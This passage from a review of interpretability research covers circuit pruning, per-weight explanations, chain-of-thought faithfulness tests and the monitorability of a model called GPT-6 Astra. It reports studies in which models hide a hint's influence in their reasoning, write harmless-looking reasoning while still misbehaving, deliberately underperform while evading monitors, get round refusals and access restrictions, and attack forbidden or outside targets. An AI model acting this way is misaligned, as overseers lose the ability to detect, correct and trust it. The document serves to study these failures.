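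One cause is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 to the right answer in the full model, and normalisation divides the total by 20, leaving 0.5. A circuit that keeps only two of these nodes adds 2. But pruning has also shrunk the rest of the vector, so normalisation might divide by 4 and again leave 0.5. When Drori made the circuits use the full model's scaling, they had to be much larger to reach the same loss. The change made them generalise better in one model but worse in another.

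Drori's experiments differed from OpenAI's method by setting removed nodes to zero instead of their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the simple pronoun task would have needed around 100 more nodes. Because of this difference in method, it is unclear how often OpenAI's own circuits have the same faults. The bracket circuit has better support than most, because predictions based on it held in the full model.

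Drori presents his results as evidence against the pruning method and against judging circuits only by their size and loss, with little bearing on whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. He proposes finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to meet it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

### Stricter ablation

A circuit's score can depend heavily on what replaces the nodes outside it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, since a node's normal resting value may be different. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) first tested circuits using activations from altered prompts as replacements. When it used averages instead, two of the circuits fell to zero accuracy, while another still scored 0.92.

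A researcher commenting on Drori's post raised another problem, which a better replacement value doesn't solve. In a large network, a pruning program can remove nodes whose effects happen to cancel out. Suppose three nodes add 2, 4 and −4 to the logit of the right answer. Removing the last two leaves the total at 2, so the first node looks like the whole circuit. The proposed solution is to add an adversary, a second optimiser that removes whichever nodes outside the circuit would raise the loss most. Here it would remove only the second node, and the total would fall to −2, showing that the second and third nodes also matter.

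An adversary with too much freedom could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in each input. The commenter's team therefore makes the adversary choose one set of removals for a whole batch of inputs.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method that splits a finished model's weights into components that add up to the originals, and estimates which components matter on each input. Its training uses adversarial ablation, which means the estimates have to hold up when an adversary chooses what to remove. The researchers applied the method to a language model with 67 million weights, much smaller than the models people use. Yan and colleagues also tried it on one matrix in GPT-2, but the original version of the method didn't reproduce the model's behaviour closely enough for them to compare circuits.

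### Removing weights after training

OpenAI's sparse models have smaller circuits. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether deleting weights from a finished model also makes it simpler, using vision transformers, which classify images. Zhang removed 70 or 90 per cent of a model's weights, retrained what was left, and extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes.

Zhang's comparison corrected for several problems Drori had found. The circuits had to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels. Zhang capped layer normalisation at the full model's scaling, because amplifying the remaining nodes further could make the pruned models wrongly appear to have smaller circuits. Zhang also trimmed the circuits to be equally faithful before comparing them.

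The weights became more modular after pruning, meaning they split more cleanly into separate groups. The circuits had about a third as many weights after 70 per cent pruning and a ninth as many after 90 per cent, but only because the whole network had fewer weights. Circuits used 15.0 per cent of the nodes in the original model and 15.6 to 15.9 per cent in the pruned ones, so a person would have slightly more parts to understand.

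Zhang also found evidence that the circuits contained the weights each class depended on. Pruning 70 per cent of the model's weights without retraining cut its accuracy on American alligators from 92 to 48 per cent. Restoring only the deleted weights inside the original alligator circuit returned it to 92 per cent. Across all the classes, restoring each class's own circuit recovered 93 per cent of the lost accuracy, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere recovered at most 42 per cent. Learned masks can therefore find parts that a model relies on if the extraction is careful enough.

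This is consistent with OpenAI's smaller circuits, because OpenAI's models learned their tasks while most of their weights were zero. Zhang suggests that such training can organise the computation around a few connections, whereas pruning after training removes connections from a computation already organised differently. Training a vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this.

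### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also test sparse training by studying individual weights, without extracting circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single weight to zero and searched a large body of text for places where the model's predictions changed. They gave the most affected passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short programs to describe when the weight mattered. For example, one weight in OpenAI's model mattered when the current token was "import" or "from".

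To score a description, let L₀ be the intact model's loss and L₁ its loss with the weight removed everywhere. L₂ is the loss if the weight is active only where the description applies, and L₃ is the loss if it is active only where the description doesn't apply:

recovery = 1 − (L₂ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L₃ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. For example, if L₀ is 2.340, L₁ is 2.350, L₂ is 2.341 and L₃ is 2.349, then recovery is 0.9, inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A weight passed if its best description scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. Without the second condition, the description "always" would have perfect recovery.

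The researchers then tested the winning descriptions on new text. The strictest test used ten separate samples and required a weight to pass reliably. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Original text | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
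| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

This supports sparse training without relying on the pruning method that Drori criticised. The exact rates are less certain because they varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, though the order of the four models didn't change. The ICML abstract *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives rates of 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones.

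Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but they count the zeros, which make up 98 or 99 per cent of the total. Most of the nonzero weights in both sparse models failed the strictest test. Some may have failed because the programs could use only nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when its description could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could look back eight tokens. A weight that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence would fail even with the eight-token window.

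The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. A reader who knows that a weight matters at the word "import" still doesn't know whether it makes a particular module's name more or less likely.

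## Written reasoning as an account of how a model reached its answer

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. People can read it without special tools, and many researchers treat it as an explanation of the answer. Experiments since 2023 have found that this text often influences the answer but can omit other influences, sometimes including the deciding one. Researchers disagree about how much the text explains, partly because their tests measure different things.

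### Part of the computation, but not all of it

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the thinking. So the text can be part of the computation. But the model also has the question in its input, and its layers can compute things that never appear in the text.

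Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12. A model works out that the third side is 13 and adds the sides to get a perimeter of 30. If the prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", the model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the source. The last step produces the answer, since the model repeats the number it has just written, but the reader is misled about where 32 came from. A model can also write that the third side is 16 but then use 13 and correctly answer 30, although adding the written lengths would give 33.

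Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, distinguished three possible failures:

1. The reasoning may be a justification written after the answer is settled. Researchers test for this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on those steps. They can also plant a cue that changes the answer, such as a hint, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
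2. The text may only give the model room to compute. Every extra token means another pass through the layers, which could do useful work unrelated to the words. To test this, researchers replace the reasoning with rows of dots and see whether accuracy still improves.
3. Meaning may be hidden in the wording. The choice of words or punctuation could carry information that a human reader would miss. If so, accuracy should fall when another model paraphrases the reasoning.

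Passing any one of these tests rules out only one kind of failure.

### The first experiments

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after examples whose right answer was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often chose B for the new question and never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. When B was wrong, they still wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks.

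Lanham's team, mostly at Anthropic, tested a model with 175 billion weights without using misleading prompts. They collected 100 samples of its reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. A typical sample had four sentences. They cut each sample off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, asking the model for its answer each time. In a separate test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

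In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a TV, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied these to get 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20, it calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67 per cent.

The next table shows five of the tasks. The first two columns of figures give roughly the average chance that an edit changed the answer, across all the places where the researchers could make the edit.

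| Task | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The model relied heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science. On the logic task, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point.

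Lanham and colleagues found little sign of the other two failures. Giving the model rows of dots in place of written reasoning didn't improve accuracy on any task. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, even though the paraphrasing model couldn't see the question. These results come from one 2023 model, so they don't rule out either failure in later models.

Smaller models sometimes relied on their reasoning more than larger ones did. On seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a larger model. This is probably because a more capable model can often find the answer without writing out its reasoning. The newest models can do this even for some hard problems.

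Written reasoning may be accurate even if the model settled on its answer early. For example, a model that already knows 264 + 964 = 1,228 may still write out a correct account of how it adds. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see the model's real process.

A changed answer is also ambiguous, because the last sentence of the reasoning usually states the answer and the model may just copy it. Cheng, Chen and colleagues examined this in *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) by giving weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning. On competition mathematics, when the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5 per cent of their first correct answers came only once the text had stated the answer. When they could continue the reasoning, 88 per cent came before that point. So the earlier steps contained information that other models could use.

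### Scoring a planted cue

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, define the usual planted-cue score. Suppose a model answers B to a question with four options. The researchers choose one of the other options at random, say C, and add the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model now answers C, another language model scores its reasoning 1 if it mentions the hint and 0 if it doesn't. If the model doesn't switch to C, the question doesn't count.

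Suppose the researchers do this for 100 questions. The model switches to the hinted answer 40 times, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those cases. The score is 10/40, or 25 per cent. In the other 30 cases, which are 30 per cent of all the questions, the model followed the hint without mentioning it. That second figure may matter more to someone overseeing the model.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In a separate test by James Chua and Owain Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model. Training models to reason at length seems to make them mention hints more often, but how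 much more depends on the test.

A model can give different answers to the same question, which is one source of error. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests should account for this variation instead of relying on single runs. In the example above, if 5 of the 100 answers would have changed to the hinted option on a second run even without the hint, then up to 5 of the 40 switches had nothing to do with the hint, and the model would be correct to leave it out of its reasoning in those cases.

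Methods for judging faithfulness are also unreliable. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two ways of judging the same reasoning gave faithfulness scores of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) found that random seeds caused more than 80 per cent of the inconsistency in the verdicts of programs that detect unfaithful reasoning. Averaging several runs removed much of it. A difference of a few points between two models in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one model's reasoning is more faithful.

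A user who sees only a model's final answer would miss most signs that a hint influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that when hints influenced open-weight reasoning models, words related to the hint appeared in 87.8 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 32.8 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, *Lie to Me* gives figures of 93 per cent and zero.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted thoughts into a model's reasoning. One such thought was that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The researchers report that the inserted thoughts change what models write, and that the models don't disclose them.

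### Cues from outside the user's message

The early tests put the hint in the user's message, but an AI agent also gets information from tools that fetch emails, files or web pages. In August 2026, Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested whether the source of the hint makes a difference in 15 open-weight models (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*).

In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue indicates whether the user is liberal or conservative. The same wording appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The cue is either a short summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, that the model has to infer them from.

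Gema and colleagues also used a stricter score that counted only reasoning containing an explicit intention to tailor the answer. Reasoning can include a single mention of a user's politics and then an argument for the user's side, with no recorded decision to take that side.

All 15 models stated this intention less often when the cue came from a tool or when they had to infer it. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. The models' answers followed the cue between 43 and 58 per cent of the time in every condition, so they hadn't simply ignored the tool results. A second judge gave higher scores but found the same pattern.

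Instructions helped only a little. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of them, and telling them someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Scores based on hints in user messages therefore probably overstate how informative agents' reasoning is.

### Testing the reasoning from inside the model

Besides the tests so far, which change what the model reads, there are others that change or examine the network. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) adjusts the model's weights to make it unlearn one step of its reasoning, while limiting other changes. The researchers then ask the question again without letting the model reason. If the answer changes, the model was relying on what the step contained. The model's general abilities stayed largely the same, so the edit was fairly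 precise.

Zaman and Srivastava used this method on reasoning that had failed the planted-cue test. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the texts they could test contained a step that mattered, for every task and type of hint. This standard is lenient, since a text with six steps passes even if only one of them matters. The texts that pass also still don't mention the hint.

In September 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared a model's internal state when it answers directly with its state when it answers after reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active in each case, removed the shared ones from the direct run, and measured

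Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

Δp is the drop in the probability of the answer, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.3 gives a Δp of 0.5. Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of other active features had almost none. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap were only 8 per cent more likely than average to have an above-median Δp. Two internal states can therefore have many features in common even if those features have little effect on the answer.

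The researchers treat a high Δp as evidence of faithful reasoning. This seems too generous, because a feature that just means "the answer is C" would be active in both runs, and removing it would make C less likely regardless of the written reasoning. They also found that features important to the answer didn't always appear in the written reasoning.

Other checks trace the model's computation as a graph. Barez and colleagues describe two examples from Anthropic's attribution graphs. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When it was asked how it got the answer, its explanation gave the method of carrying digits taught in school. In the second, a trigonometry question included a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but the graph showed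 that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value to fit. A graph can itself be wrong, since it comes from a substitute network. In 2026, Shen and colleagues applied the idea more systematically by comparing each sentence with the circuit behind it and training a detector to recognise mismatches.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a detector that uses the J-lens to read which words each layer is making more likely as the reasoning progresses, without building a graph. For Qwen3, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.75 across five datasets, where guessing would give 0.5. The truncation test averaged about 0.61, and a language model that judged the text alone averaged about 0.58. So the network's activity contains evidence that is hard to get from the text. VERITAS still makes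 many mistakes, and it learned from examples already labelled faithful or unfaithful, so it also depends on the quality of those labels.

### Whether chain of thought counts as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't an adequate explanation without further checks. They set four conditions for a faithful one: each step matters, the answer depends on the reasoning, the text includes every critical cause, and the logic is sound. The last condition is odd, because a faithful account of a bad argument would be unsound. They concede this but still list soundness as necessary.

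Their main reason for doubt is that a transformer runs many computations in parallel, while text describes one step after another. A model asked for the square root of 144 may retrieve a memorized answer, calculate it, and match the question to similar problems, all at the same time. Deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" then doesn't change the answer, because the other methods still produce 12.

Barez and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought. About 22 per cent had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. They want developers to test faithfulness and report the results before claiming that a system is interpretable, but they don't object to reading chains of thought for communication or monitoring.

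Zaman and Srivastava reply that planted-cue tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one, because any short text leaves things out and the hint may be one of them. They tested this by sampling the reasoning many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90 per cent for Gemma 3 4B but below 50 per cent for the two Llama models. For hints hidden in metadata or formatting, extra samples made little difference.

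The Gemma result is less reassuring than it sounds because a user normally sees only one sample. If each sample has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent samples have an 81 per cent chance of including at least one mention, but a user who sees one sample will usually see none. Zaman and Srivastava more convincingly show that a hint can affect the answer through the reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions it. In that case, the reasoning helps cause the answer, but the reader still doesn't know that the hint influenced it.

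Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, approach the question differently. They argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do on similar inputs. They gave 18 models descriptions of people from seven datasets and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Each model gave an answer and a self-explanation, which is its own account of that answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a second real patient who differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

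gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 75 to 82 per cent, it removes 7 of the 25 percentage points of error, a gain of 28 per cent. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, and the researchers reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

Some explanations misled the predictors. In roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve in a dilemma where staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

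Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in every model family, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But the advantage was small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with self-explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes. In all five families, explanations from other models provided about 90 per cent of the benefit, so most of it didn't depend on this information.

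These findings are compatible with those of Barez and colleagues. Mayne and colleagues measured the average predictive value of explanations on ordinary cases, while planted-cue tests look for a particular omission. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease mainly from age and chest pain, but also defers to any opinion the user expresses. An explanation that mentions only age and chest pain will help people predict the model's answers for other patients, but it will fail a planted-cue test because it leaves out the user's opinion.

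A false explanation can also lead to good predictions. The refusal letter in the earlier loan example wrongly gave low income as the reason, but it would have helped people predict decisions about other real applicants, because income and debt were perfectly correlated in the lender's records. Mayne and colleagues used real records to avoid the strange inputs that make other tests unreliable, but using real records also makes false explanations like this one harder to detect. They caution that their score is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

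### Training models to write more faithful reasoning

Some researchers have an external program run the reasoning, so that the answer has to follow from it. Others try to train models to write more faithful text. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that lets another model predict what would have happened without a cue:

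1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the same question without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the first answer and its reasoning, and predicts the answer to the question without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to make the simulator's prediction correct.
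4. Training makes the successful rewrite more likely and the original reasoning less likely.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the donut their husband was saving, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B answered no and didn't mention the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no.

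A model could game a simple count of such admissions by always claiming that the cue influenced it. Hase and Potts therefore use

score = √(share of real influences detected × (1 − false-alarm rate))

A model that always claims influence has a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent and scores zero. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the share of influences detected from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent before and after training, the score rises from 0.34 to 0.92. Prompting worked much less well, even when the prompt described the test.

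The gains carried over to some new cues. Hase and Potts trained on six cues and tested on six others, and Qwen3-235B's score on the new ones rose from 35 to 70 per cent. Training GPT-OSS-20B on one dataset also improved its scores on three others by 28 to 47 points. But Qwen's score rose only from 53 to 57 per cent on cues against an answer, such as a fake comment marking an option as incorrect.

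Hase and Potts also trained models on more general changes to the question, such as replacing "most" with "least". This raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the improvement came from changes in the answers, not from better reasoning. Training on cues didn't help with these general changes, nor did training on general changes help with cues. The models seem to have learned to report particular kinds of influence, which is a much narrower skill than describing how they reach their answers in general.

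Training on the content of reasoning can also teach models to hide misbehaviour. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who penalised models when a monitor found signs of misbehaviour in their reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and continued to misbehave. Hase and Potts reduce the incentive to hide by penalising reasoning that conceals a cue's influence, but not the decision to follow the cue, so their trained model still tells the user what they want to hear in the donut example.

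## GPT-6 Astra and reasoning that is not written down

A chain of thought is useful to a monitor only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model could solve much harder problems without written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could. Astra's chain of thought also revealed less about its misbehaviour, although Astra misbehaved less often in most tests. Researchers have proposed competing explanations for the change, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

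### Why hard tasks leave a written trail

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main argument for using written reasoning as a safety measure. In a transformer, a result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token. Suppose a model has 48 layers and each layer can do one step of a calculation. If the calculation has 100 steps and each depends on the one before, the model needs three passes through its layers, so it has to write at least two tokens along the way.

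On hard tasks, the chain of thought serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand it, because models learn to write from human text. If the most dangerous actions, such as covert sabotage, require long reasoning, a monitor should see some of that reasoning. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, sometimes with phrases as plain as "Let's hack". This habit also helps monitors, but a model could lose it without becoming less capable.

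The argument shows only that some of the reasoning has to be written down. The incriminating part may be short enough to stay inside the network while the written part looks harmless. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures in four Qwen and Gemma models on tasks that required written reasoning.

Developers mostly reward reasoning models for right answers, and readable reasoning is a by-product. Korbak and colleagues describe several ways models could lose this readability or make their reasoning less reliable as a record. More training on right answers alone could pull the text away from ordinary English. Rewarding the reasoning for being short or inoffensive could make it a less accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Rewarding attractive final answers could have the same effect, because the same weights produce the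 reasoning and the answers. New architectures could also let models do long calculations without writing anything.

### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can predict relevant facts about the model's behaviour. A chain of thought can be monitorable without being fully faithful. For example, a model might write that it will cheat on a coding task by editing the tests, but give a false account of how it found the tests. Its chain of thought is partly unfaithful, but a monitor can still tell that the model cheated. A faithful chain of thought written in a private shorthand would be useless to a monitor that couldn't read it.

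Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced the score that OpenAI uses:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

If a monitor catches 80 per cent of the runs in which a model cheats and clears 90 per cent of the honest ones, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores zero, because it never clears an honest one. The tests ask three kinds of question:

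- Did a change to the prompt, such as an added hint, influence the answer?
- Which steps did the model take to solve the problem?
- Does the output have a particular property, such as cheating on a coding task?

OpenAI compares monitors that see only the chain of thought, only the model's actions and outputs, or both. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan and colleagues released most of their test data and the scoring code.

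Monitorability and faithfulness can also change separately. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), models trained to write shorter reasoning usually became less faithful, as measured by how well their reasoning predicted their answers to related questions. But they acknowledged biasing factors about as often as before, so monitorability mostly stayed the same. Where it did fall, it fell more in models whose reasoning had shortened more.

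### What fell in Astra

In the first set of tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the models had no reason to hide anything. A monitor that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths. A monitor that saw everything also scored lower on Astra, but one that saw only actions scored higher.

Most of the drop came from Astra writing less, and sometimes nothing. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. The gap persisted on a test of destructive actions and on health questions that included a patient's opinion. Astra's answers shifted with the opinion, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Its final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, which explains part of the better action-only score.

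OpenAI also tested whether the models could control their reasoning text when told to, for example by using only lowercase letters. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so the fairest comparison is between texts of similar length. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 per cent. OpenAI had earlier called low control good news for monitoring. It had also found that control decreased with more post-training, but in Astra control increased during reinforcement learning.

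The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on competition mathematics without written reasoning. It rated problems by how long they would take a person, then found the difficulty at which each model succeeded half the time. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra's figure could be too high if the model had seen some of the problems during training.

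In other tests, OpenAI instructed the models to misbehave and sometimes to avoid detection:

- Both models deliberately underperformed on questions about dangerous knowledge, lowering their accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told them to evade detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate mistakes and nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which sees the whole run, caught almost none from either model.
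- OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target in a hacking exercise. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack if Astra didn't know about the monitor. It caught substantially fewer if Astra knew, even without an instruction to hide. A monitor that also saw the actions caught them all.
- Astra had to solve mathematics problems secretly while writing software. OpenAI chose problems that Astra needed 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and a monitor that saw everything always noticed.

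The mathematics result supports Korbak and colleagues' argument, since Astra could not hide reasoning that it had to write down. But fewer tasks now require written reasoning. Deliberate underperformance is particularly hard to detect because a wrong answer may look like an honest mistake. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to do this covertly.

### Fewer violations

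OpenAI released Astra anyway, largely because the model was more likely to respect restrictions. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automated safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a forbidden target during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
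| Caused a harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The coding result is the weakest evidence of better behaviour, because OpenAI judged misalignment in those tasks by reading the chain of thought. If Astra reveals less there, it could be flagged less often without behaving better. The first three results depend on what the models did, so this problem affects them less.

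Astra may also have behaved well because it recognised some of the tests. In the coding simulation, its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Excluding tasks where either model showed such awareness left Astra with about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. However, this method can exclude only tasks where a model writes that awareness down.

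AISI found a serious remaining problem in simulated hacking exercises. When the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. An explicit ban reduced this to 2 of 500 runs.

### Reusing layers

One suspected cause of Astra's unwritten reasoning is recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers several times before writing a token. Models built this way are also called looped transformers. If T is the number of loops, the effective depth is

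effective depth = layers used once + T × looped layers

If the 48-layer model in the earlier example ran all its layers four times, its effective depth would be 192. It could then finish the 100-step calculation without writing anything. Looping adds no weights, so counting them would not show this extra depth.

News reports in September 2026 said that Astra uses a looped design. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, treats the design as established and reports that OpenAI denies that the design caused the loss of monitorability.

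OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning text. It is also fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training. The statement about architecture doesn't cover Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, which is the ability that looping would be expected to increase most directly.

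The other main explanation is that more capable models need fewer written steps. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark *MonitorBench*, found that more capable models tended to be harder to monitor. If greater capability is the cause, avoiding looped designs would not be enough to keep reasoning visible.

### Changing the number of loops

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (October 2026) tested how looping affects small open models in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. They used two Ouro models from ByteDance, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights. These models normally run their layers four times, but users can change the number. The researchers tried four, six and eight loops without changing the weights.

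In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the right answer as a user's guess. The researchers measured how often a monitor could tell that the guess had influenced the model:

score = share of correct answers flagged / minimum share due to the guess

Suppose a model answers 40 per cent of questions correctly without the guess and 80 per cent with it. At least half of its correct answers with the guess are then due to the guess. If the monitor flags 30 per cent of all the correct answers with the guess, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 per cent. The researchers capped the score at 100 per cent.

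The clearest drops came when they told the models to conceal the guess. The table shows the smaller model's scores under that instruction.

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. Changes in accuracy and reasoning length didn't explain the drops, since neither was significantly correlated with the change in score. This is reasonably good evidence that extra loops can make reasoning less revealing, though only on some tasks and under an instruction to conceal. Eight loops is also twice the models' default.

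Wang and colleagues also compared another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. With no instruction to conceal, Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 81.35 per cent, while the others averaged between 67 and 77 per cent. The models had different training data and abilities, so this doesn't show that looping is harmless, but it is evidence against the idea that looped models are always harder to monitor. None of the looped models is close to Astra in capability, so the experiment can't establish what caused Astra's results.

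### The trend at other developers

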